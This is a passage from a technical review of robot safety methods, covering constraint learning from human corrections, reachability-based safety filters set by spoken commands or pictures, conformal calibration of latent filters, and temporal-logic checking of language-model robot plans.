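The pendulum task has two weights, a box 8 units wide and a radius of 0.02. Xie and colleagues calculate a bound of 17.28 corrections, but they omit the factor $\tau_2 = \pi$. Including it gives 15.6, which rounds up to a bound of 16. For a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights, the formula gives 69, and learning took 25 to 30 corrections.

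The bound is much weaker for the constraints in the user studies, which have 20 weights. Each correction is guaranteed to remove only 5% of the volume, so up to 44% could remain after 16 corrections. In a drone game where each weight ranges from −80 to 100, the bound is about 2,100 corrections if the acceptable ball has a radius of 1. Users needed far fewer, presumably because many combinations of weights produce acceptable motion and users could stop once the robot moved acceptably.

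### When the true constraint is outside the family

The initial box may not contain the true weights. If they were (3, 1) in the rug example, corrections would keep pushing the first weight towards its upper limit of 2. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining region then shrinks onto the boundary of the box. Their algorithm therefore checks, after $K-1$ corrections, whether any weight is very close to its limit, and if so reports that the assumed family probably does not contain the true constraint. They tested this on the pendulum by capping both weights at 0.8 when one of the true values was 1. The weights moved to the boundary, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

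The proof assumes that suitable weights exist outside the box, so it applies when the weight range is too narrow but not when a feature is missing. If the danger is spilt coffee and no feature describes the cup's tilt, there may be no correct weights, and the proof does not guarantee that the remaining region will end up at the boundary. The test can also raise a false alarm when a true weight lies just inside its limit. With a bound in the thousands, a user would give up long before the algorithm reached the test.

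### Two games and a watering pot

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 students at Arizona State University who had not used the system before. In the drone game, participants pressed keys such as "left" and "up" to teach a simulated drone to fly through a narrow gate. In the arm game, they taught a simulated arm to pass its gripper between two bars. A drone trial succeeded when the drone reached its targets six times in a row without a collision. In both games, a trial failed if the participant gave up or made more than 25 corrections.

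| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate, simulated | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Gripper and slot, simulated | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water, real arm | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Updates took about 0.15 seconds each in the games, and the simulation paused during each one. On the real arm, a separate process calculated the update while the controller kept running.

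The drone learned only part of the gate. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept rising towards the top edge, where it received most of its corrections. The average learned boundary matches the top edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if its target is below the gate. Like demonstrations, corrections provide information only about the places the robot goes.

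In the pouring task, the arm carried a watering pot past a sink whose exact position the controller did not know. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it by hand. The researchers kept the nozzle sealed during learning and opened it for the final test. A trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink, regardless of how much spilt elsewhere. The controller's cost function rewards moving to the end point but not pouring, so the learned constraint also had to make the arm tilt the pot, and it therefore describes the task as much as it sets a safety rule.

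### Do people correct towards safety, and in time?

The assumption about direction does not require people to always push towards safety. In the drone game, the initial weights keep the drone from approaching the gate, so early corrections have to loosen the constraint. The inequality allows this because a correction can lower $B$ by reducing the task cost. Safety counts for more as the margin shrinks, which Xie and colleagues think matches how a driver behaves near an obstacle.

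The timing assumption is riskier. Suppose the true weights in the rug example are (1.8, 0.6) and the user reacts only when the robot plans to move to (0.5, 0.4), which is already on the rug. The safe-plan condition then requires $0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2 < 1$. The true weights give 1.14, so the robot discards them permanently.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested when people correct a robot. Sixty participants supervised a real arm placing shapes in holes. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for half of them and in 25% for the other half. People missed 2.8% of necessary corrections with the better robot and 11.3% with the worse one. When the arm's motion was direct or made its goal obvious, they corrected the better robot with about 15% of its path left and the worse one with less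 than 5% left. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The study tested placement errors rather than dangerous ones, but a robot that has only begun to learn its constraint also fails often, so its users may well correct it late.

People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful, because a learner may treat the lack of a correction as approval. Unnecessary corrections are probably more harmful to Xie and colleagues' method, because they can rule out acceptable weights. A missed correction only delays that method, since it learns nothing when the user doesn't intervene.

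If the robot leaves the region that the user considers safe, the user can trigger an emergency stop (the Enter key in the games) and restart it from a safe place. Xie and colleagues treat all motion before the stop as safe in the user's view, which partly makes their timing assumption true by definition. The algorithm doesn't update the weights after a stop, so the robot learns nothing from the clearest sign that it has gone wrong. Mistakes were harmless in the tests because the simulated drone could be restarted and the nozzle in the pouring task was sealed. A real drone might hit the gate before anyone could stop it, since its barrier enforces the robot's current guess rather than the user's actual limit.

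### Why ignore the size of the push?

Many earlier methods use the size of a correction as well as its direction. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, explain that the size becomes harder to get right as the robot improves. If a robot is 10 centimetres to the right of the desired path, any push to the left of less than 20 centimetres brings it closer. At 1 centimetre away, left is still the correct direction, but the push must be less than 2 centimetres, so it is easy to overdo. Their method learns an objective, not a constraint. In a user study with two games, it had a higher success rate and needed fewer corrections than methods that use size. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that size is a poor guide, because greater physical effort went with only slightly more precise corrections.

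Xie and colleagues' comparison overstates the advantage of their method. On the pendulum, their method needed 11.76 corrections on average, while a method that treats each correction as an exact gradient needed 240.38. The gradient method used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.02, which typically limits each change in a weight to about 0.02. If both methods started from the same weights, the gradient method had to raise one weight from −2 to 1, which takes about 150 corrections at that rate, however informative each one is.

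The more useful comparison is with a maximum likelihood method that treats a correction as a sign that the robot is near the boundary. That method became inaccurate when simulated users corrected further from the boundary, while the directional method stayed accurate.

Other studies have examined what a robot can learn from when a person intervenes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that timing helps a robot infer early where the user wants it to go, but adds little when the robot needs to learn a precise constraint. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn from the motion before an intervention as well as after it. This helped predict when people would step in, which could warn a robot of an upcoming correction. The study did not test whether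 this makes the robot safer.

### One wrong key

If the user in the rug example presses "right" by mistake, the robot discards the half of the square that contains the true weights, and later corrections cannot restore them. Those corrections push the robot's guess towards the line that the mistake created. This line runs through the middle of the square, so a test that checks only the outer boundary may miss the problem. Xie and colleagues say wrong corrections were the main reason trials failed. They suggest averaging several corrections before each cut, relaxing the inequality slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections.

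Follow-up work from the same laboratory in 2025 and 2026 addresses this weakness, but it learns from comparisons between pairs of motions instead of pushes. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the learner collects ten answers at a time. If it allows for three wrong answers, it keeps every candidate reward function that agrees with at least seven, so the true one is kept unless more than three answers are wrong. With 30% of a simulated user's answers reversed, a walking robot trained this way scored 417 out of a possible total of about 473, while one trained with a standard method scored 277. These tests set the allowance to the actual error rate, which nobody would know with real users. Setting it at 30% when the actual rate was 20% made little difference, but allowing for no errors hurt performance considerably.

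*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion policies, which produce a robot's actions by gradually removing noise from random actions. It reports strong performance with 30% of the answers corrupted. Neither study learns a safety constraint or repeats the experiments with the drone and the watering pot. Voting would also make a robot slower to respond to its user, because the robot has to wait for a batch of corrections before changing its constraint. In the pouring task, successful participants needed about seven corrections in total, fewer than one batch of ten.

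## Telling a robot what to avoid in words or pictures

A user who wants a robot to stay out of a taped-off area could repeatedly push it away from the tape, or could say "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". Speaking is quicker for the user but leaves the robot with more to do. It has to find the tape, work out how much floor the tape encloses, and check its motion against a constraint that was added after it started moving. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) recomputes the robot's safety filter after each command. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains one filter in advance for many possible constraints, and the user selects a constraint by providing a picture of what must not happen.

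### States from which there is no escape

Both systems use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the largest safe set and the actions that keep a robot inside it. Suppose a robot always drives at 1 metre per second and can turn by at most 1 radian (57°) per second, so its tightest turning circle has a radius of 1 metre. If it is heading straight for a long wall from 0.8 metres away, it will hit the wall however hard it turns. The robot has not yet entered the failure set, which is the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Qadri and colleagues call the set of such states the backward reachable tube.

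The method describes both sets with a value function $V(s)$, the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from state $s$. Let $g(s)$ be the distance to the failure set, with negative values inside it, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. Then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the margin now, and the second is the best the robot can do from the next step onwards. Where $V$ is negative, the robot is in the tube. For the long wall, $V$ is simply the distance to the wall minus the room the robot needs to turn:

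| Distance to the wall | Heading | Room needed to turn | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Straight at the wall | 1.0 m | 0.5 |
| 0.8 m | Straight at the wall | 1.0 m | −0.2 |
| 0.8 m | 30° to one side | 0.5 m | 0.3 |

The last two rows have the same position, but only one is safe. A filter must therefore account for the robot's heading as well as a map of forbidden floor.

Santos and colleagues solve a continuous-time version of this equation with a disturbance of up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis, always in the worst direction. The filter leaves the planner in control while $V$ is above a small positive threshold that allows for delays. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best worst-case outcome.

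The drawback is that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the solver stores $V$ on a grid. A ground robot has three variables, two for position and one for heading. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) reports that a drone model with ten variables took 3.7 hours, even when split into smaller parts.

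### Starting from the old filter

Santos and colleagues' robot starts with a map of walls and furniture and a value function for that map. When the user says what to avoid, the vision-language model OWLv2 draws a box around whatever matches those words in the camera image. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor and adds the resulting patch to the failure set, which leaves the value function out of date.

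A solver that starts from scratch sets $V$ equal to $g$ everywhere and applies the equation until the values stop changing. Warm-starting begins with the old $V$ instead. Tape in one corner of a room changes few values elsewhere, so most of the old values are still nearly right. Herbert and colleagues prove how warm-starting affects the result, which depends on the direction of the change.

Adding a forbidden area can only lower the true values. The old $V$ is then too high in some places but never too low, and applying the equation repeatedly lowers it to the exact new answer. Removing a forbidden area leaves the old $V$ too low, and repeated updates may fail to raise it. In an extreme case, every state has a value of −1 when the user lifts the ban. Each state takes the best value among the states it leads to, which are all −1, so nothing changes and the filter keeps forbidding everything.

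Lifting a ban on one rug is easier, because the floor around the rug already has positive values, and these spread inwards along any path the robot could take off the rug. In general, the method guarantees that the new filter will be safe after a ban is lifted, but the filter may be too conservative. Herbert and colleagues found the exact answer in almost all their tests and had to construct odd starting values to make the method stall.

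Warm-starting is not always faster. In one small example, enlarging the failure set took 6.0 seconds with a warm start and 6.4 from scratch, but shrinking it took 9.3 seconds with a warm start and 6.0 from scratch.

Whether an area to avoid was removed or added also matters while $V$ is still being recalculated. After a removal, every intermediate version of $V$ is conservative, so the robot can use it immediately. After an addition, the intermediate values near the new area are still too high, and the filter may let the robot enter a state it cannot escape. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) proves for a related filter that each iteration either keeps a safe filter safe or makes an unsafe one less unsafe. This supports using the partial result, but doesn't guarantee safety before the calculation finishes.

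In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) have the robot treat all the floor it has not yet seen as an obstacle, so each camera image can only enlarge the permitted area. The old filter therefore stays valid however long the update takes. They also recalculate values only around newly seen floor. In one simulated test, this cut the average update from 45.7 seconds to 0.6, compared with 26.3 for warm-starting alone.

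This approach is cautious early on, when most of the floor is unseen. It resembles Zhang, Durfee and Singh's rule that a robot may change nothing until the user gives permission. Santos and colleagues do the opposite with the user's wishes, allowing the robot onto mapped free floor until somebody objects. An objection therefore always shrinks the safe set, and the old filter is wrong from the moment the user speaks until the update finishes.

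The system never removes anything from the failure set, because each update takes the union of the old set and the new patch. A patch stays even if the owner rolls up the rug or says that the robot may cross it after all, or if the detector added the patch by mistake. Warm-starting could handle a removal, though the result might be conservative, so this limit comes from the rule for updating the map and not from reachability.

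### Two homes and a strip of caution tape

Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes, with the user giving a spoken command at the start of each run. In one home, the user said "Avoid the free weights area" about a workout corner with a mat and barbells. In the other, the user said "Don't drive over the rug" about an expensive rug in a hallway. The mat and rug are flat, so a map built from the robot's sensors shows them as free floor. The test compared robots with and without a filter, and with and without the spoken constraint. The cost-to-goal metric is based on the robot's average distance from its goal over the trip.

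| Robot | Broke a constraint? | Cost to goal, gym | Cost to goal, hallway | Filter active, gym | Filter active, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, map only | Yes, in both | 1.83 | 3.39 | – | – |
| Planner and filter, map only | Yes, in both | 1.95 | 3.40 | 0% | 12.4% |
| Planner with spoken constraint | Yes, in both | Collision | 3.19 | – | – |
| Planner and filter, with spoken constraint | No | 2.10 | 4.06 | 23.8% | 61.7% |

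Only the last robot avoided both the furniture and what the user had told it to avoid. Its cost was 15% higher than the plain planner's in the gym and 20% higher in the hallway, where the filter was in control for most of the trip. Santos and colleagues report only whether each method broke a constraint in each home, not how often it did so over many runs, so the result shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

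The third robot failed even though its planner took the forbidden area into account. In the gym it found no other path and collided. In the hallway it slowed down, failed to find a way round and then drove over the rug. The planner gives routes through an obstacle a high penalty, so it can still choose one when it finds nothing better. It also ignores disturbances. A planner that treated the area as a hard limit might have done better, but the comparison does not include one.

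A real wheeled robot received the command "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". With the plain planner, it cut through the area and arrived in 17.6 seconds. With the spoken constraint but no filter, it hit an obstacle. With the full system, it went around the area and arrived in 26.2 seconds, with the filter active 29% of the time.

In the gym, the researchers also delayed the command. The filter update took 3 seconds, during which a robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second could travel 3 metres. When the command came 9 seconds into the run, the planner without a filter slowed down but could not turn in time, while the filtered robot stayed out of the area. At 12 seconds, the command came too late for the filtered robot as well, and it entered the area. Even then, the value function gives the action that gets the robot out fastest.

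### From a phrase to a patch of floor

Reachability keeps the robot out of the failure set it is given, but that set can be wrong. In the gym, Santos and colleagues compared the area the robot marked as forbidden with the true area of the mat and weights. With the phrase "floor mat and weights", the marked area was 0.83 times the true area. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true area, because the detector's box covered most of the room. Several descriptions of the hallway rug all gave a ratio near 1.

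Some of this error comes from the wording of the instruction. A user who says "workout room" may well mean the whole room, but the scoring counts that as a mistake. The ratio of 0.83 is more dangerous than 4.04, even though it is closer to 1, because it leaves part of the forbidden floor open. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the patch is in the right place, so a box of the correct size beside the mat would score 1. Overlap, which was measured separately, was fairly low in both homes. Santos and colleagues explain that the robot ignores distant pixels to avoid marking free floor by mistake, and they found that this did little harm because the robot mainly needs to see what is near it.

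Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, tested the box method again, with their own filter in place of reachability. Over 20 simulated runs with instructions such as "avoid the swimming pool", the robot respected the instruction in 70%. In 45% it ran out of time because the forbidden area was too large and blocked its way. With their own method of marking the area, the robot respected the instruction in every run and ran out of time in 5%. This method combines two kinds of image segmentation. One finds the object from its description but gives a blurred outline, and the other gives sharp outlines but doesn't identify which object the user meant. The method keeps the sharp regions that overlap enough with the blurred one.

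A tighter outline is not always better, because a box drawn around caution tape includes the floor that the tape encloses, whereas an exact outline would forbid only the tape. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the extent of the forbidden region an explicit choice. A vision-language model labels each hazard with one of four relations: on, near, around or between. "Around" a wet-floor sign extends the region beyond the sign, and "between" a row of traffic cones includes the gaps.

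One robot infers safety rules from camera images and a general instruction to behave safely, so the user doesn't have to name the hazard. In 60 simulated runs, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a version that had to choose its rules before setting off. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the success rate was 86.6%. Most of the failures came from putting a constraint in the wrong place or misidentifying an object, and fewer came from choosing the wrong rule.

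Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe if their estimate of the detector's reliability is right. They also assume that an update never makes the ground under the robot forbidden. The command at 12 seconds in the gym shows how a spoken constraint can come too late for the robot to stay out of a forbidden area.

Some instructions concern speed or height rather than a place, such as "move slowly near the bed" and "do not go beneath the table." Feng and colleagues use a language model to fill in a form with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. An engineer can read the form, and the model can prompt the user to clarify an unclear instruction. In 60 attempts, it produced a correct form 52 times and prompted for clarification the other 8.

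At each step, Feng and colleagues' filter simulates 50 sequences of controls over a short horizon and looks for one that stays safe. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the version. The filter has no stored value function to update, but in exchange it gives up the formal guarantee that the robot will always have a safe action at the next step. Feng and colleagues consider this acceptable for a slow robot that can brake within a few steps.

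### One filter for many pictures

Some limits apply to the objects a robot moves rather than to the robot's own position. Suppose a robot arm is sweeping chocolates across a table and the user wants to keep them out of one corner. The robot sees only camera images, and nobody has written a formula for the distance between an image and the failure set. In Agrawal and colleagues' system, the user specifies the limit by supplying a picture of the chocolates in that corner.

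The system first learns a world model. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers, and its predictor estimates the next latent state after an action. For the sweeping task, the model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements and 300 of a person steering the arm. The filter then trains on the model's predictions, so the arm does not have to make mistakes on a real table.

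In place of distance, the system uses similarity. It encodes the user's picture as $z_c$ and compares it with the current state by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The raw latent states turned out to be a poor basis for this, because they encode many features of an image besides the ones that matter to the user. A small network called a projector therefore converts each $z$ into a new list $\tilde z$. It learns from labelled pairs of images, so that two images come out as similar when the objects are in similar places. The failure set for a picture is then

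$$F_{z_c} = \{\, z : -\text{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c) \le \delta \,\}.$$

With $\delta = -0.8$, for example, every state with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the picture counts as a failure.

The value function takes the picture as an extra input, $V(z; z_c)$. During training, the system repeatedly picks a random image from its recordings, treats it as the forbidden outcome and learns how close the robot would come to it with the best possible avoidance. At run time the user's picture replaces the random one, so the value function doesn't have to be solved again when the picture changes. The filter lets an action through if $V$ at the predicted next state is above $\delta$, and otherwise takes over.

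The projector discards everything its labels do not cover, including information the filter needs. In a simulated driving task, the projected states kept the car's position but lost its heading, which determines whether the car can still turn away in time. The filter's fallback policy stayed safe in 50% of runs when the filter received only projected states, compared with 92% when it received the full latent states. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use the projector only to measure similarity.

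The labels also determine in advance how the system interprets a picture. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could be a warning about the corner, chocolates or the position of the brush. The projector for the sweeping task learned from the positions of the objects, so the system interprets every picture as being about where the objects are.

### What the calibration covers

The threshold $\delta$ sets how closely a scene must resemble the picture to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues chose it using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of past cases to bound the error for the next one. Suppose a designer has 99 pairs of images that the user considers to show the same failure, and wants the system to recognise at least 90% of such pairs. The designer calculates the negative similarity of each pair, sorts the results from lowest to highest and sets $\delta$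 to the 90th. The negative similarity of a new pair of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it is at or below $\delta$ with a probability of at least 90%.

In general, with $N$ pairs and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest result, and

$$\Pr\big(-\text{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z') \le \delta \;\big|\; \text{the user considers the pair similar}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

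This bound holds however good or bad the similarity measure is. A poor measure leads to a looser threshold, which catches the similar pairs along with many harmless ones. The bound requires the new pair to come from the same source as the calibration pairs, and it applies to one such pair, not to every moment of a run or to every possible picture.

The calibration also applies only to similarity, but the filter compares $\delta$ with the learned value function $V$. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this would be correct if the value function were perfect. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin subtracts $\delta$ from every value, so comparing $V$ with $\delta$ gives the same unsafe set as solving the problem again with the new threshold. A designer can therefore make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. But reinforcement learning only approximates the value function, and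 Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors are small. Calibrating the value function directly would require labels for states from which failure is unavoidable, which are much harder to get than labels for failures.

The driving task illustrates the gap between recognising a failure and avoiding one. The threshold for recognising failures was based on a miss rate of 0.5%, but in tests started from 250 states from which the car could still escape, the fallback policy entered the forbidden circle in 7.6% of runs.

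Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found another way a valid bound can mislead. They calibrated filters that judge actions directly to accept at most about 2% of hazardous actions. In their simulated maze, a filter built on an ordinary world model met this target overall, accepting 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions made hazardous by a randomly placed block, which the encoder had dropped from the latent state. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never both refused the hazardous action and accepted the safe one.

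This filter also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for a filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. Conformal calibration limits missed hazards but not needless refusals. Mootz and colleagues did not test AnySafe, but they group it with designs that add a component on top of an unchanged world model. A projector added this way cannot recover an object that the encoder left out.

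The bound also doesn't cover errors in the world model's predictions. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), the robot compares each prediction with what its camera then shows. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of latent states the filter considers, and it acts on the lowest value in that range. The guarantee concerns how often the range is wide enough, not the accuracy of the values, which still come from the learned function.

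### One filter against several

In the driving task, a simulated car moved at a constant 1 metre per second in a square 3 metres wide, and the user's picture showed the car at the centre of a forbidden circle with a radius of half a metre. Because the task is simple, Agrawal and colleagues could calculate the true value function on a grid and compare the learned filters with it. They tested AnySafe on 50 pictures, but tested the filter with a fixed constraint only on the circle it was trained on, in the middle of the square.

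| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Runs in which the fallback policy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint, from images | 0.965 | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 0.942 | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.755 | 83.6% |
| Any constraint, with exact position and heading | 0.964 | 98.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones. AnySafe did nearly as well as the specialised filter while covering far more constraints. The small difference in accuracy comes from the unsafe states, of which AnySafe missed about twice as many. Its false positive rate was 8.2%, against 4.1% for the specialised filter, and the reported precision fits these figures only if a "positive" is a state that the filter judges safe. The last row suggests that much of the remaining risk comes from working with images, since a filter that knew the car's exact position and heading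 was safer for any constraint.

Calibration controlled the size of the forbidden area without retraining the filter. When the calibration labels marked circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

For the robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden region, then replayed them with AnySafe's filter. The objects came too close in under 2% of the recorded states. The comparison system had a fixed filter for each of three regions of the table and used whichever best matched the picture. It could not reliably enforce arbitrary constraints. When a picture showed objects between two of the regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. This is a fair demonstration of flexibility, but the fixed filters had never been trained on the space between the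 regions. On the three regions they were trained on, AnySafe's values were similar to theirs.

### Recomputing or selecting

AnySafe responds to a new constraint as soon as it has encoded the picture, whereas Santos and colleagues' robot needed 3 seconds to recompute its filter. A new picture also replaces the old one, so the user can lift a constraint, which Santos and colleagues' system does not allow. However, AnySafe requires data collection, labelling and training beforehand.

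Recomputing has an advantage when several constraints apply at once. Suppose a robot can avoid the rug only by turning left and the tape only by turning right. Separate filters for the rug and the tape would each classify the robot's state as safe, even though it cannot avoid both. A solver that receives the two areas as one failure set detects the conflict. AnySafe takes one picture at a time, and running it twice would miss the conflict.

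The two methods offer different kinds of guarantee. With Santos and colleagues' method, reachability keeps the robot out of the forbidden area, apart from small errors caused by the grid, provided that the failure set, motion model and disturbance limits are correct and the update has finished. The vision-language model's errors have no bound, and Santos and colleagues leave its calibration to future work. AnySafe bounds errors in recognising the failure but does not guarantee that the robot will avoid it.

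The detector accepts almost any phrase as a new constraint, but the system turns each one into an area of floor to avoid. AnySafe can forbid outcomes such as objects in the wrong place, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles something in the world model's training recordings. AnySafe is therefore limited to constraints that those recordings cover.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) combines the two approaches by training one filter that takes its constraint in words, including several constraints in one instruction. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the paper compares this filter with separate filters for each object. The table shows the results with camera images, over 50 scenes per task.

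| Filter | Collisions, moving a block | Success, moving a block | Collisions, wiping a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| One filter per object | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| One filter for all instructions | 46% | 40% | 72% |

The general filter was safer than the specialised ones in one task and less safe in the other, and many collisions still occurred in both. Naming an object as forbidden did make contact less likely. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object in the block task, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the instruction named it as forbidden and in 74% if it did not. For objects that the filter had not seen in training, these figures were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made much less difference. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter provides no guarantees.

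Tabbara and colleagues had hoped that a vision-language model could also supply the failure labels for training, so that no one would have to define each constraint by hand. They gave eleven models the constraint in words, along with 250 images that showed failures and 250 that did not. The most accurate model overall recognised 56.4% of the failures. Another recognised 85.6% but also labelled nearly two-thirds of the harmless images as failures. They used exact distances from the simulator for the labels instead.

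In a more modest use of these models, ordinary geometry defines the forbidden area and the model adjusts how cautious the filter is. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, built a robot that keeps 0.405 metres further from a person than from a harmless object in the same position. The model takes 0.158 seconds to respond, about nine times as long as one control step, so it runs in parallel with the filter and the robot never waits for it. If the model mistakes a person for a box, the robot passes uncomfortably close, but the geometric filter is still there to prevent a collision.

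## Checking a language model's robot plans against logical rules

Many recent robots use a large language model as the planner. The model receives an instruction in English and a map, and returns a list of actions such as "walk to the fridge, open it, put the salmon inside". This list leaves the fridge open, which the safety filters in the previous section would not detect because they check how the robot moves. An engineer can write a rule in temporal logic, such as "if the fridge is opened, it must later be closed", and have a small program check the list against it before the robot moves.

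### From a rule to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot opens the fridge". It combines them with "not", "and" and "implies", and with operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, take "until" as basic and derive "eventually" and "always" from it:

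| Operator | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| $a \,\mathbf{U}\, b$ (until) | $b$ holds now or at some later step, and $a$ holds at every step before that | Basic |
| $\mathbf{F}\,a$ (eventually) | $a$ holds now or at some later step | $\text{true} \,\mathbf{U}\, a$ |
| $\mathbf{G}\,a$ (always) | $a$ holds now and at every later step | $\neg \mathbf{F}\, \neg a$ |

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, give the household rule that a robot must close the fridge if it has opened it. As a formula, this is

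$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{open} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{close}).$$

The formula can be turned into an automaton whose states record what the rest of the plan must still satisfy. At the start, this is the formula itself. After "open", it is the formula plus "eventually close", and after "close" it is the formula alone again. No other action changes it. The automaton therefore needs only two states, "nothing pending" and "must still close", and it accepts a plan that ends in "nothing pending".

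| Step | Action | Automaton's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to the fridge | Nothing owed |
| 2 | Open the fridge | Must still close |
| 3 | Put the salmon in the fridge | Must still close |
| 4 | Walk to the table | Must still close |

The automaton rejects this plan, but would accept it if the fourth action were "close the fridge". By contrast, no later action can repair a broken "never" rule, so the automaton for such a rule has a trap, a state it cannot leave.

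"Until" can also create an unintended obligation. Yang and colleagues translate "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" as $\neg\text{grab pie} \;\mathbf{U}\; \text{fish in fridge}$. The four-step plan satisfies this formula at step 3. A robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone breaks the rule, because $\mathbf{U}$ requires the fish to go in the fridge at some point. The weaker operator $\mathbf{W}$, used in the rule about the soiled cloth, doesn't require the second condition to ever become true.

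LTL originally described infinite sequences, but a robot's plan is finite. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses a version for finite sequences, in which every formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the formula. The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice.

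### Writing formulas from the current map

Most people would state a safety rule as "don't harm anyone", not "never go to region 21". Whether a robot must avoid region 21 depends on who is standing there. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025; accepted for journal publication in February 2026) describes RoboGuard, a system that converts general rules into specific ones while the robot is running. In the main experiments, an engineer gave it three general rules in advance: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

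A second language model, separate from the planner, receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions and the current map. The map is a graph of regions joined by paths, with objects attached to the regions. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes formulas whose propositions combine a robot function with something on the map. For one indoor map, its output included these:

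| General rule | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm anyone | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{goto(ground\_21)}$ | A person is there |
| Do not harm anyone | $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{goto(doorway\_1)} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{goto(doorway\_1)})$ | The robot must not block the doorway |
| Respect privacy | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{inspect(person\_1)}$ | Inspecting people violates their privacy |
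| Avoid hazardous areas | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{goto(construction\_1)}$ | It is a construction zone |

RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" into a single safety specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and converts it into an automaton that reads the planner's proposed actions. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, RoboGuard returns the plan. Otherwise it returns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ instead.

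Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this step produces a plan that is safe according to $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The theorem covers only enforcement, and they acknowledge that the robot is safe only if the generated formulas express what the designer meant. If the second model overlooks the person in region 21, the theorem still holds, but the robot may drive into that person.

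The proof also describes the specifications as co-safe, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to confirm them. "Never go to ground_21" is not co-safe, because the robot could always go there later. A finite plan can still be checked against this rule, but the guarantee lasts only until the plan ends, so the next plan needs its own check.

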